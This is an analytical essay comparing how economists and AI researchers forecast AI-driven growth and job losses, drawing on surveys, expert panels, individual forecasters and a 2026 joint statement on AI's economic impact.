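Others in the discussion disagreed. One wrote that doubting that superintelligence will arrive in the next decade is mainstream throughout academia, and that economists' distrust of grandiose claims is generally healthy. Another thought that economists simply expect less capable AI. Byrnes himself conceded that many computer scientists and neuroscientists make similar mistakes.

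The survey evidence fits Growiec's description better than the claim that economists merely expect weaker AI. Economists expected about as much AI progress as AI experts did, but forecast less growth in the rapid scenario than either the experts or the public. Their training could explain the lower growth forecasts, but so could knowing more about past growth.

The forum comments are weak evidence. Economists who join a forum about AI risk are likely to be those who already disagree with their colleagues, and they are explaining other people's beliefs. Their comments also describe how training shapes beliefs, which is different from reputational pressure because an economist whose training makes fast growth seem impossible isn't hiding a different view.

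### A growing field

A writer on the same forum claimed in 2026 that fewer than a dozen economists take transformative AI seriously. Growiec considers the topic niche but thought this was an underestimate. The NBER volume alone refutes the claim, since the seven chapters in the top row of the table have 13 authors between them.

The field has grown quickly. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024) came out of a workshop at Asilomar, California, in March of that year. In 2025 Brynjolfsson and colleagues proposed a research agenda with nine "Grand Challenges", from economic growth to safety. That year Stanford also hosted an event for a second collection of essays, *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2025). It has also offered a summer course on the subject, mainly for graduate students.

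Prominent institutions have been willing to discuss extreme outcomes. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, an article in the NBER's periodical, Anton Korinek calls it "crucial" for economists to analyze transformative AI. At a seminar announced in the Hoover Institution's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), Jones asked whether society is massively underinvesting in reducing AI's dangers. In June 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published an article whose scenarios ranged from slightly faster growth to superabundance and human extinction.

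Someone who cited the Dallas article on the forum offered an explanation other than professional pressure for why economists write so little about the extremes. The commenter argued that economics studies scarcity, which would not exist if everyone were dead, and that if AI made thinking almost free, the world would be too different to model with confidence. This resembles the complaint about uninteresting theory that Cunningham heard. But Restrepo was able to model such an economy, because computing power stays scarce in it and determines what people earn.

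Institutional support doesn't prove that the pressure has disappeared. A young economist may still worry that a hiring committee will see the field as a fad. But some incentives now work against skepticism. Microsoft, which sells AI, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation supported the NBER workshop, and an invitation to a prestigious conference gives economists a good reason to take up its subject.

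Some economists have also left academia. Becker observes that many of the most influential people working on the economics of AI are former academics like Cunningham, or people like Leopold Aschenbrenner and Tamay Besiroglu who might otherwise have become academic economists. If those who expect the most from AI tend to leave universities, the economists who remain will be more skeptical on average, even if nobody changes or hides an opinion.

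### How far pressure could move the forecasts

The testimony is good evidence that some economists feel pressure to avoid the subject. But it comes from too few people to establish how common that pressure is, and most of them are unhappy with the profession. It also contains no example of an economist who privately expected one growth rate and published another.

Suppose a quarter of the economists in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* secretly expected very fast growth but gave ordinary answers, while the rest answered honestly. Their true median growth forecast for the late 2040s, assuming rapid AI progress, would be a little over 4 percent instead of 3.5. The AI experts' median was 5.3 percent. Nearly half of the economists would have to be hiding a forecast of 10 percent or more for their true median to reach that level, which Amodei has talked about, and the survey quoted nobody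 by name.

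## How economists and AI researchers explain each other's forecasts

Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher, argues that four ideas from economics textbooks make it hard for economists to imagine advanced AI. He means a bundle of chips, software, electricity and remotely operated robots that can do what ambitious adults do, such as founding a company, running it for years and learning new skills along the way. He agreed that nothing like this existed when he wrote.

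### Four ideas from the textbook

Economists sort inputs into labor, which people supply, and capital, which includes machines and buildings. In today's economy, this distinction also separates the inputs that look for work and start businesses from those that people have to put to use. The AI Byrnes describes is a machine, so economists classify it as capital and expect it to make workers more productive, as capital usually has.

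But Tyler Cowen, one of the economists he criticizes, had written that AI is not well described as more labor, more capital or more TFP, though it is some of each. The categories of labor and capital may mislead individual economists, but growth theorists have built models in which money can buy labor in the form of machines, and the case for explosive growth comes largely from those models.

Byrnes also challenges the assumption that markets settle at a price. Population growth doesn't make labor worthless, because more people also bring new demand and new businesses. Manufactured goods tend to get cheaper as firms make more of them. AI workers would have both properties. Suppose one produces $50,000 of value a year and costs $15,000 to build, and that the cost falls by 20 percent every time their number doubles. After five doublings, an AI worker costs about $5,000. If its work is still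 worth $50,000, building another is more profitable than before, so firms never want to stop.

One commenter replied that a market can stay in equilibrium while it grows, and that economists routinely model this. That is correct, and the models that produce 30 percent growth are usually equilibrium models. The same commenter suggested that electricity and chips could become scarce, so that costs would rise with production instead of falling. Byrnes thinks these shortages would be brief because producers would design around them, and he points out that a brain runs on sugar, water and oxygen.

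The underlying disagreement is about how much scarce inputs matter. In Trammell and Korinek's simplified model, tripling land's share of income cuts growth after automation by three-quarters. Byrnes expects growth far beyond anything in economic history, and compares AI with a bacterium that can copy itself in a day. The comparison shows that fast self-copying is physically possible, but it doesn't help much in estimating how fast an economy full of data centers could grow.

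His third argument is that economists treat GDP growth as a measure of how much the world changes. If AI is cheap and regulation keeps everything else expensive, GDP might rise slowly while daily life becomes unrecognizable. A commenter answered that an AI able to transform the world would have to transform many industries, which would show up in GDP. But Clancy, a skeptic, makes nearly the same point as Byrnes. He expects industries with explosive progress to become cheap and, as a result, a small share of GDP. People who accept this argument have less reason to object to low growth forecasts, which could be right even if Byrnes is right about AI.

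Byrnes argues that economics teaches people to think about trade and forget conquest. Students learn that trade benefits both parties, even though a much stronger party may gain more by killing the other and taking everything. He thinks people who know some colonial history ask sensible questions about what a new intelligent species would want, until economics courses teach them to stop.

This describes introductory courses better than it describes the profession. Acemoglu, the most prominent economist skeptical of fast AI-driven growth, shared a Nobel Prize for research on institutions. That research deals at length with colonizers who extracted wealth by force. According to The Logic, he also said that if AI companies achieved artificial general intelligence, it would be "goodbye to democracy, goodbye to shared prosperity, goodbye to jobs." His low growth forecast therefore doesn't come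 from an inability to imagine powerful AI.

Byrnes has a better case against Acemoglu's method. He objects that the ten-year forecast assumes no major new AI techniques and doesn't say so prominently, even though language models barely existed ten years earlier. He would accept the assumption if Acemoglu had stated it in the first sentence. More generally, economists who dismiss advanced AI are taking a side in a technical dispute among AI experts, and AI researchers who predict 30 percent growth are taking a side in a dispute among growth theorists.

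*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* contains the hardest evidence for Byrnes to explain. Under rapid AI progress, the AI experts' median growth forecast for the late 2040s was only 1.8 percentage points higher than the economists', though presumably few of the AI experts have spent years with economics textbooks. The economists' low forecasts look like the blind spot Byrnes describes, and economics training could explain some or all of the difference between the groups, but not why both medians are far below explosive growth.

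### Besiroglu's talk at Stanford

Tamay Besiroglu gave economists a more sympathetic explanation of their skepticism in October 2025. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which hosted him, announced in an abstract that he would explain the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts. The explanations come from a summary by Alma Mater, whose student reporters appear to have gotten at least one name wrong, so his exact wording may have been different.

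Besiroglu said that economists anchor on the steady growth since the Second World War. They know that ignoring earlier centuries makes a forecast less certain, but consider the recent trend the safest basis for one. AI researchers also extrapolate from a recent trend, and theirs has a much shorter record than economic growth. In his debate with Clancy, Besiroglu relied heavily on the growth in computing power used to train AI, which he said had doubled every six months for a decade. (He put the total increase at 100-million-fold, but twenty doublings make about a million.) Clancy replied that this increase had not yet made the economy grow any faster.

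Besiroglu also said that economists like simple models they can check against data, and regard full automation as too speculative to forecast. He tried to accommodate them with a calculation like the one in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, but for a $50,000 data-center chip that matches the brain's computing speed. If software could use the chip as efficiently as a brain uses its neurons, the chip could earn back its price in about a year, and the stock of AI workers could double annually.

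Economists can check the price of the chip, but how quickly it pays for itself also depends on the efficiency of future software, which nobody has measured. If the software were a tenth as efficient as assumed and the chip's earnings fell in proportion, the chip would take about ten years to pay for itself, and many chips would be obsolete by then. The calculation is a good reason to take fast growth seriously as a possibility, but it still relies on the kind of speculation that economists object to.

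His third explanation is that economists mostly study what happens when existing tools get cheaper and spread, and pay less attention to new abilities. This fits Acemoglu's calculation very well, but not Jones and Tonetti, whose model has machines taking over new tasks every year, or Korinek, who expects AI to keep moving from easier tasks to harder ones.

Besiroglu runs Mechanize, a startup that builds simulated workplaces for training AI, with the goal of automating all work. He suggested at Stanford that progress in simulated office work might persuade economists, and his company helps to produce that kind of evidence. But in 2023, before Mechanize existed, he was a researcher at MIT and Epoch AI and already gave explosive growth a 65 percent chance, assuming that AI could automate the vast majority of tasks. Someone who thinks AI will soon do most work has a good reason to start a business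 that depends on it, so a link between people's beliefs and their investments doesn't establish which caused the other.

### Amodei's unemployment forecast

Economists most often explain technologists' forecasts by pointing to money. According to Kashmir Reader, Acemoglu said that people who build AI often fall prey to "motivated reasoning" about what their models can do. He was responding to Dario Amodei, whose claims about jobs have changed several times. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, gives the history:

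- **May 2025:** AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years.
- **January 2026:** AI is a "general labor substitute for humans" and could create a lasting underclass.
- **May 2026:** If AI automates 90 percent of a job, people will spend all their time on the other 10 percent and become about ten times as productive.
- **June 2026:** Lasting job losses might be an intrinsic property of the technology.

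American unemployment was 4.2 percent in June 2026, so a rise to 10 percent would put roughly ten million more people out of work. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* notes that the Great Depression is the only time on record when American unemployment stayed above 10 percent for long. Goldman Sachs expects AI to raise the unemployment rate by about half a percentage point while workers adjust.

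In July, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labor market. Unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose jobs involve many of the tasks that people use Claude to automate. He also didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

Lichtenberg presents this as a refutation of Amodei, but Amodei's five-year forecast runs to May 2030, while McCrory was looking one year ahead. McCrory's comparison is also a poor test of the claim about entry-level jobs, because official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job. A graduate who never gets a first job doesn't count as an unemployed lawyer or consultant. If half of entry-level jobs disappeared at an even pace over Amodei's five years, about 14 percent of them would be gone by October 2026. The Stanford payroll study put the relative decline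 in employment among young workers in the most exposed occupations at 13 percent in 2025 and at 19 percent in its 2026 revision. That decline began before Amodei's prediction, covers only some white-collar jobs and may have causes other than AI, but it leaves his forecast about entry-level jobs still open. His forecast about unemployment has little support so far.

Comparing McCrory and Amodei is the best available way to separate the influence of discipline from that of financial interest. They work for the same company and presumably both gain if it does well. McCrory, an economist, expects gradual change, while Amodei, a former AI researcher, expects upheaval, as one would predict if training mattered more than money. But their jobs could also explain the difference, since McCrory's is to analyze current data and Amodei's is partly to warn about the future.

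Financial interest also predicts little about what people in the industry say. Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI companies use, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called the idea that AI will wipe out half of all jobs "ridiculous", as reported in The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026). An AI company benefits when customers believe its product can replace employees, but also when voters aren't frightened enough to demand strict regulation. Someone determined to find a commercial motive could therefore find one for Amodei's warning, Huang's dismissal and McCrory's reassurance.

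In *AI job losses*, the columnist Olson applies the same suspicion to a viral essay by Matt Shumer, an entrepreneur and investor, that predicted the rapid loss of professional jobs. The essay was viewed more than 80 million times, but Olson found no quantifiable evidence for mass job losses in its 4,783 words. This lack of evidence is a better criticism than the one about motive because readers can check it. Olson also mentions that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, said in early 2026 that AI would automate most or all professional tasks within 18 months, a prediction that will be easy to check in the second half of 2027.

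Economists have interests and causes too. Acemoglu campaigns for "pro-worker AI", which is AI designed to make employees more useful instead of replacing them, and for taxes that would encourage it. When *The Economist* attacked his life's work in August 2026, he called the article a hit piece and suggested that the magazine was defending AI. Mint's *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu's views on AI need to be debated* likewise describes the magazine's policy views as congenial to AI companies. Watson's *Was der «einflussreichste Ökonom der Welt» über KI denkt, gefällt nicht allen* points out that such accusations are hard to prove.

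It's more useful when people disclose their interests. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, Gans (2026) opposes Acemoglu's proposal to confine AI to safe uses and admits he is biased, because the rule would probably ban his startup's product. He argues that the proposal would stop most people from experimenting with AI and leave discovery to a few. Readers can assess this argument without knowing about his startup.

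Acemoglu's worst case for employment is also close to Amodei's. He said in an October 2026 television interview, covered in NDTV Profit's *AI Could Triple Unemployment In Next Decade, Warns Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu*, that American unemployment could triple within ten years if businesses and governments do nothing. Tripling the June rate gives 12.6 percent, which is within Amodei's range. Acemoglu allows twice as long and describes a danger that policy could avert. Even so, anyone who attributes Amodei's forecast to motivated reasoning because he is a chief executive would need another explanation for a forecast of similar size from Acemoglu, who is a professor.

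### Adoption and comparative advantage

Another common complaint is that technologists confuse what AI can do with what people will let it do. AI Frontiers uses medical imaging as an example. AI reads scans more accurately than most radiologists, but a hospital that wants to rely on it has to deal with device regulators, malpractice liability, insurance billing codes and state licensing boards. The EU's AI Act also classifies medical AI as "high-risk", which adds compliance work.

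Clancy has a much longer list of obstacles to explosive growth. Crops take time to grow and diseases take time to progress. A robot may have to learn a trade as slowly as an apprentice, because the data don't exist until someone does the work. People may want human judges, teachers and musicians. Some AI will be used in contests where rivals' efforts cancel out, such as advertising campaigns. He doesn't think any one of these obstacles would prevent explosive growth, but he expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to add up.

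Besiroglu had considered most of these objections. He answered that companies could test a hundred rocket designs at once instead of one a year, and that AI could design better experiments and simulate others. On regulation, he pointed out that the cost of training a given AI system falls by about 60 percent a year. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost about $10,500 ten years later, and a government would need extraordinary surveillance to control who does it. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* also discusses slow experiments, missing data and legal limits. The complaint about neglected adoption costs therefore applies more to a viral post than to the more careful forecasters, who know about the obstacles and expect AI to overcome them faster.

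Clancy rightly called these rebuttals speculative, but his estimate of the small bottlenecks' combined effect is also speculative because he doesn't attach numbers to them.

Economists also accuse technologists of misunderstanding comparative advantage, the principle that people gain by specializing in the work for which they give up the least, even if someone else does everything better. The economics writer Noah Smith applied it to AI in 2024. Suppose an hour of AI time can produce $1,000 worth of research, or do bookkeeping that would take a person four hours and is worth $200. As long as AI time is limited, a company loses $800 for every hour it moves from research to bookkeeping, so it will use the AI for research and hire a person to keep the books, although the AI is better at both.

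The comparative advantage argument is a valid answer to anyone who thinks that jobs must disappear as soon as AI can do them, but it doesn't guarantee good wages. If companies build so much AI that an hour of it costs $4, a bookkeeper who needs four hours to do what AI does in one can earn no more than $1 an hour, even though the bookkeeper still has a comparative advantage and may still have a job. Restrepo's model of wages gives the same result. So technologists who predict that AI will make most human work nearly worthless aren't necessarily making a beginner's mistake. They assume that AI will become abundant, while economists who cite comparative advantage assume that it will stay scarce.

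### Radiologists and fax machines

Economists who distrust AI researchers' predictions often bring up Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern AI. In 2016 he said that "people should stop training radiologists now" and called it obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The *New York Times* reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had over 400 radiologists, 55 percent more than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had been talking only about image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

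His mistake was mainly about what radiologists do. Besides reading images, they talk to patients and other doctors, perform procedures and decide which scans to order. If reading images takes 40 percent of their time, software that did all of it perfectly would let them handle two-thirds more patients. Hospitals would need fewer radiologists only if demand grew by less than that. An economist would probably have raised this in 2016, so the case supports the view that AI researchers know less about jobs than about AI. It is weaker evidence against forecasts of what happens once AI can do every part of a job.

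Economists have also made bad predictions. In 1998 Paul Krugman, who later won the Nobel Prize, wrote that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. Social media users brought this up after Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told people to trust economists about jobs. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Dario Is Wrong* reports LeCun's reply that one economist being wrong once doesn't make all economists wrong. By the same reasoning, Hinton's mistaken prediction doesn't make all AI researchers wrong.

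The two errors fit the stereotype. The AI researcher overestimated how fast a technology would change work, and the economist underestimated one. But people remember these examples because they fit, so a fair comparison would need dated predictions from both professions, chosen before anyone knew the outcomes.

### People who disagree with their own field

LeCun defended economists and, according to Capacity, also told people not to listen to Amodei, Altman, Yoshua Bengio, Hinton "or me on this topic", but to listen to Aghion, Brynjolfsson, Acemoglu, Andrew McAfee and David Autor instead. These economists also disagree with one another. Brynjolfsson's most optimistic projection with Baily and Korinek is 40 times Acemoglu's forecast.

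The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton make the most developed case for gradual change from inside AI research. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its economic effects to unfold over decades. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the building of useful products, and adoption, which is limited by how quickly people and organizations change. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Like the economists, they cite the history of factory electrification as evidence.

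Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will cause explosive growth, but they are computer scientists, so economics degrees can't explain their view. They are known as skeptics because of their book *AI Snake Oil*, and may find it as awkward to predict such growth as a growth economist would.

| Person | Field | Employer | View |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Computer science | Princeton | Economic effects over decades |
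| LeCun | AI research | Formerly Meta | No long-term mass unemployment |
| McCrory | Economics | Anthropic | No noticeable AI unemployment within a year |
| Clancy | Economics | Open Philanthropy, in 2023 | 10 to 20 percent chance of explosive growth after near-full automation |
| Korinek | Economics | University of Virginia | 18 percent growth is possible if AI automates all work |
| Besiroglu | Economics and computing | Mechanize | 65 percent chance of explosive growth after near-full automation |

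Clancy's employer was a major funder of work on the risks of advanced AI, and colleagues such as Davidson and Cotra took explosive growth seriously. He knew their arguments but still did not expect explosive growth. Korinek, who worked in an ordinary economics department, gave much higher estimates.

A few exceptions don't show that discipline has no effect, since the two groups' average forecasts could still differ. In the survey, which is better evidence, at least a quarter of the AI experts forecast less growth under rapid progress than the median economist did, so knowing someone's profession helps only modestly in guessing their forecast. It helps most with very high forecasts, which are much more common among AI experts.

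Clancy suggests that the two sides may be divided less by discipline than by how far they trust models outside familiar conditions. He thinks his own distrust of economic models in such conditions also underlies his skepticism about AI. He reasons that if pure thought could reliably forecast a transformed economy, a machine with vastly more intelligence would be powerful enough to transform one. Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar view of the limits of intelligence, and predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Economics may attract or produce people who think this way, since many elegant economic models have failed, but computer scientists such as Narayanan and Kapoor do too. Researchers could test the idea by asking economists and AI researchers how far they trust a well-supported model outside the conditions that produced its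 data, then checking whether the answers predict their growth forecasts better than their degrees do.

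## Whether economists revise their views as AI advances

The best AI agent completed 2.5 percent of the freelance projects in the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025 and 41 percent about a year later. Economists who base their growth forecasts on evidence should revise them at least a little in response to gains like this. Those who hold theirs mainly out of professional habit will revise them less than the evidence warrants.

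It's hard to say how much economists should revise their growth forecasts, because a forecast combines a judgment about what AI will be able to do with a judgment about how that would affect growth. Suppose an economist thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI will be able to do nearly all cognitive work within ten years, and a 5 percent chance that growth would then exceed 10 percent a year. Multiplying the two gives a 1 percent chance of such growth. If new models lead the economist to raise the first probability to 60 percent, the overall chance rises to 3 percent, but the economist's median growth forecast barely changes. News about AI's abilities provides little information about the second judgment, so a small change in growth forecasts can be the right one.

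Forecasters who use evidence well shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise next. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) applies this principle to AI forecasts. Anyone who expects to raise an estimate next year should raise it now, so economists who raised their forecasts slightly every year would be reacting too slowly, even if each revision looked open-minded.

### Two votes by the same panel

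The Chicago panel that Gordon and Dahl studied has voted at least twice on whether AI will substantially raise growth in income per person. The Kent Clark Center's *AI and Productivity Growth* reports the votes from 2023, and its *AI and Growth* reports those from late 2025, when a European panel also voted. The percentages give more weight to more confident panelists.

| Answer | US panel, 2023 | US panel, late 2025 | European panel, late 2025 |
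| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agree or strongly agree | 46% | 46% | 44% |
| Uncertain | 50% | 47% | 50% |
| Disagree | 4% | 8% | 6% |

The American panel's level of agreement was the same after two years of rapid AI progress, but this was a considerable revision for economists who expect new technologies to spread slowly, because the second question covered an earlier period. The 2023 question was about growth in the two decades after the next ten years, or roughly 2033 to 2053. Barry Eichengreen of Berkeley agreed with it partly because those dates fit the usual delay before a new technology produces economic gains. The later question was about the next ten years, and as many panelists expected a substantial effect by 2035 as had earlier expected one by the middle of the century.

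Some of the apparent change between the two votes may not reflect revised views. Eric Maskin of Harvard voted "uncertain" in 2023 because faster growth might take longer than ten years to arrive. The question allowed for that, and others may have misread it too. Ten of the 45 panelists in late 2025 had also joined since the first vote.

The polls don't define "substantial" either. In the Kent Clark Center's record of the European comments, Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the IMF, thinks AI will more likely than not add at least half a percentage point to productivity growth. Ricardo Reis of the London School of Economics expects 0.6 to 1.3 points and calls that significant. Antonio Fatás of INSEAD also expects growth to increase, but not by a large amount. An economist can therefore agree with the statement and expect seven times as much from AI as Acemoglu does, without expecting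 anything close to explosive growth.

The panelists' comments may reveal more than the totals. In 2023 Richard Thaler of Chicago doubted that AI would affect growth more than the internet had, since the internet and the smartphone together "did not move the needle". In late 2025 Blanchard wrote of unemployment that history is "not necessarily a guide this time". Iván Werning of MIT made a similar remark in May 2026, in comments published by the Kent Clark Center. Larry Samuelson of Yale, however, still expected AI to create many new kinds of jobs, as earlier technologies had. A few comments can't establish a trend, but they show prominent economists questioning the precedent their profession most often relies on.

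### Forecasting panels

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, regularly surveys AI scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and superforecasters. In February 2026 it used the same three scenarios as an earlier study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. LEAP's members thought rapid AI progress was more likely than that study's respondents had, but their growth forecasts were similar. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the earlier study's median first, then LEAP's.

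| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 2.5%, 2.5% | 3.3%, 3.0% | 2.5%, 3.0% | 3.5%, 4.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5%, 2.5% | 3.7%, 4.0% | 3.0%, 3.0% | 5.3%, 6.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5%, 2.5% | 3.7%, 3.5% | 2.5%, 2.5% | 4.0%, 3.4% |

Economists' growth forecast for the late 2040s is half a percentage point higher in LEAP than in the other study. LEAP's economists also forecast half a point more growth in the slow scenario, so they seem to expect faster growth in general. The higher forecast is therefore not good evidence of a response to AI progress. Chance could also explain differences of this size, because the two studies surveyed different people and LEAP included only 54 economists.

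Economists can expect faster AI progress and almost no extra growth without contradicting themselves. Economists in the earlier study expected rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth, so doubling its probability from 14 to 28 percent should raise their average growth forecast by 0.14 points. That change would be hard to notice in a survey where most people round their answers.

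LEAP has also asked one question twice, which is a better test of revision because researchers can compare each person's two answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how important members expect AI to be by 2040, on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, but barely changed among the public.

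The institute doesn't give a separate figure for economists, so we can't tell from this result whether they revised their views less than AI researchers did. Superforecasters had relied on historical trends more than any other group in the growth survey, yet they revised their views almost twice as much as the experts. This suggests that people who start from a cautious reading of history can still change their minds.

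About three-quarters of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15 percent moved further up and 11 percent further down. The share of experts who thought level 8, an impact comparable to electricity's, was the most likely outcome rose from 38 to 53 percent. Gradualist economists had been making that comparison for years.

Even these forecasters may be revising too slowly. Experts in the same survey predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median prediction was 3.4 hours. On May 8, the research group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which meant that most of the progress the experts had expected by December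 had arrived within three weeks.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes a later wave, in which experts associated rapid AI progress with a doubling of GDP growth in advanced economies. If growth started at around 2 percent, it would rise to about 4 percent, similar to LEAP's February forecasts.

### "We Must Act Now"

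On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, released a short statement about AI's effect on the economy. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists the statement's organizers as Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham, all of whom had been urging economists to study transformative AI.

The statement makes three claims. The first is that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". The second is that this "could" transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with risks such as large-scale job losses and opportunities such as much higher living standards. The third is that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand these effects and steer AI in a direction that "complements humans and benefits society".

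The signers disagree about much else. They include Paul Krugman, who once compared the internet's economic effect to the fax machine's, and Yann LeCun, who had told people to trust economists rather than AI executives about jobs. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* also lists Joseph Stiglitz, Ben Bernanke and senior people from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The statement had nearly 2,000 signers two days after its release, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), which attributes the broad agreement to how short and vague the text is.

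The statement contains no growth rate or probability, which limits what we can infer about the signers' growth forecasts. An economist who sees a 90 percent chance of 2 percent growth and a 10 percent chance of 15 percent growth has a median forecast of 2 percent but could still consistently sign it. The average economist in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* had already given a 14 percent chance to AI that surpasses people at most tasks by 2030. Many of these economists could probably have signed the first claim a year earlier without changing their forecasts.

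Signing the statement is still evidence of what economists will say in public. Under the definition of transformative AI used throughout this debate, the statement's second claim is that the next ten years of progress could lead to transformative AI. Economists at the 2025 NBER workshop had mentioned that they feared seeming credulous if they wrote about transformative AI. Less than a year later, 16 laureates signed the statement.

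John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution, the best-known critic, accepted most of the premise. He agreed that AI "might have big effects" and could have risks. But he objected to asking policymakers to steer it "before they have any idea what they're doing", and was glad that nobody had tried to steer the steam engine. He disagrees with the organizers mostly about government, so his refusal isn't evidence that he expects slow growth.

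Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, didn't sign either. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *We are driving in the fog* that Slok had complained about the data a week before the release. Economists often classify jobs by their "exposure" to AI, but Slok found five competing measures, some based on what workers do with AI and others on what it could in theory do for them. The theoretical ones give higher numbers, and the five differ most on the jobs that seem most at risk, such as telemarketing and tax preparation. These differences are a serious problem for any forecast, high or low, that starts from a share of exposed tasks.

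### What changed for Acemoglu

Acemoglu's signature attracted the most attention because he had published the lowest prominent growth forecast. Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize with him, also signed. The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can't see where AI is taking the* describes both as former skeptics of the idea that AI threatens jobs. It also quotes Brynjolfsson as seeing "a notable change in the profession", though as an organizer he had a reason to present it that way.

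On growth, Acemoglu has become more skeptical, if his public position has changed at all. He voted "uncertain" in the 2023 poll and disagreed in the late 2025 one. In his comment, published by the Kent Clark Center, he wrote of "huge uncertainty" and argued that applications able to raise productivity substantially didn't exist yet. The second question covered an earlier period, so he could have cast both votes without changing his view. In May 2026, two months before he signed, he still saw little evidence of effects on high-skilled workers outside coding.

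He has become more worried about jobs. He told the *New York Times* that recent advances concerned him, and that it would be "really disruptive" if AI did to office work what robots did to factories, only faster. He still doubted that AI would advance as fast as its promoters expect. By October he was warning that American unemployment could triple within ten years.

An economist can consistently fear large job losses and expect little growth. Suppose a company replaces an employee who costs $50,000 a year with software that costs $48,000 and does the same work. One person loses a job, and the company saves $2,000 a year. If this happened to five million workers, the total saving would be $10 billion, or about 0.03 percent of US GDP. The unemployment rate would rise by almost three percentage points if none of them found other work. Acemoglu has long argued that companies choose too much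 automation of this kind and too little AI that makes workers more productive.

This also explains why he could sign so readily. The statement's last claim, that AI should complement humans, is close to the "pro-worker AI" he was already campaigning for. In a post on X, quoted by Axios, he wrote that the pursuit of artificial general intelligence is effectively a plan to displace people from meaningful work, and that steering AI must therefore be a first priority. His signature is good evidence that he considers the issue urgent, but it is very weak evidence that he would now use a higher number in his 2024 calculation.

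### Forecasts about jobs

Surveys from the same months show that economists are far from agreeing that AI will destroy jobs. The *Wall Street Journal* surveyed 16 leading economists in June 2026, and beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) reproduces a summary of their answers. The Kent Clark Center's *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?* (2026) reports the Chicago panel's May poll. The Indeed Hiring Lab also surveyed more than 100 US economists and labor market experts.

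| Survey | Question | Expect harm | Expect no harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kent Clark Center, May 2026 | Substantial rise in unemployment within ten years | 9% | 25% (most of the rest uncertain) |
| *Wall Street Journal*, June 2026 | Net change in the number of jobs | 5 of 16 | 8 no change, 3 growth |
| Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026 | Effect on employment over the next year | 52% | 13% no effect, 35% gain |

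The share of pessimists ranges from 9 to 52 percent, and much of that range probably comes from differences in the questions. A mild drag on hiring is much easier to believe in than a substantial rise in unemployment across the advanced economies. Many panelists also answered "uncertain" when they had that option. Erik Hurst of Chicago and James Stock of Harvard pointed out that workers displaced by technology tend to leave the labor force, so the Chicago question, which asked about unemployment, would miss them.

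The *Journal*'s result is consistent with the statement that followed a month later, because someone can think no net change in jobs is the most likely outcome and still believe that AI could displace workers on a large scale. In the Chicago poll, 9 percent agreed that unemployment would rise substantially, but 51 percent expected AI to reduce the earning power of many high-skilled workers.

In the Indeed survey, 61 percent of panelists said that over the previous year they had raised their estimate of AI's potential to displace college-educated workers. People's memories of their own past opinions are unreliable, but this is the clearest sign that a majority of labor economists have changed their minds about something important.

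### Why economists' views may have shifted

New evidence is the simplest explanation for the change in economists' mood. By the summer of 2026, AI agents had improved greatly and employment data for young workers had started to look worse. Brynjolfsson's dashboard with the payroll company ADP, which follows 4.6 million workers, shows employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI falling by more than 4 percent a year. An April *New York Times* article quoted by Semafor reported that many economists still blamed high interest rates for graduate unemployment and suspected companies of using AI as an excuse for layoffs, but were "starting to take seriously" the possibility of disruption.

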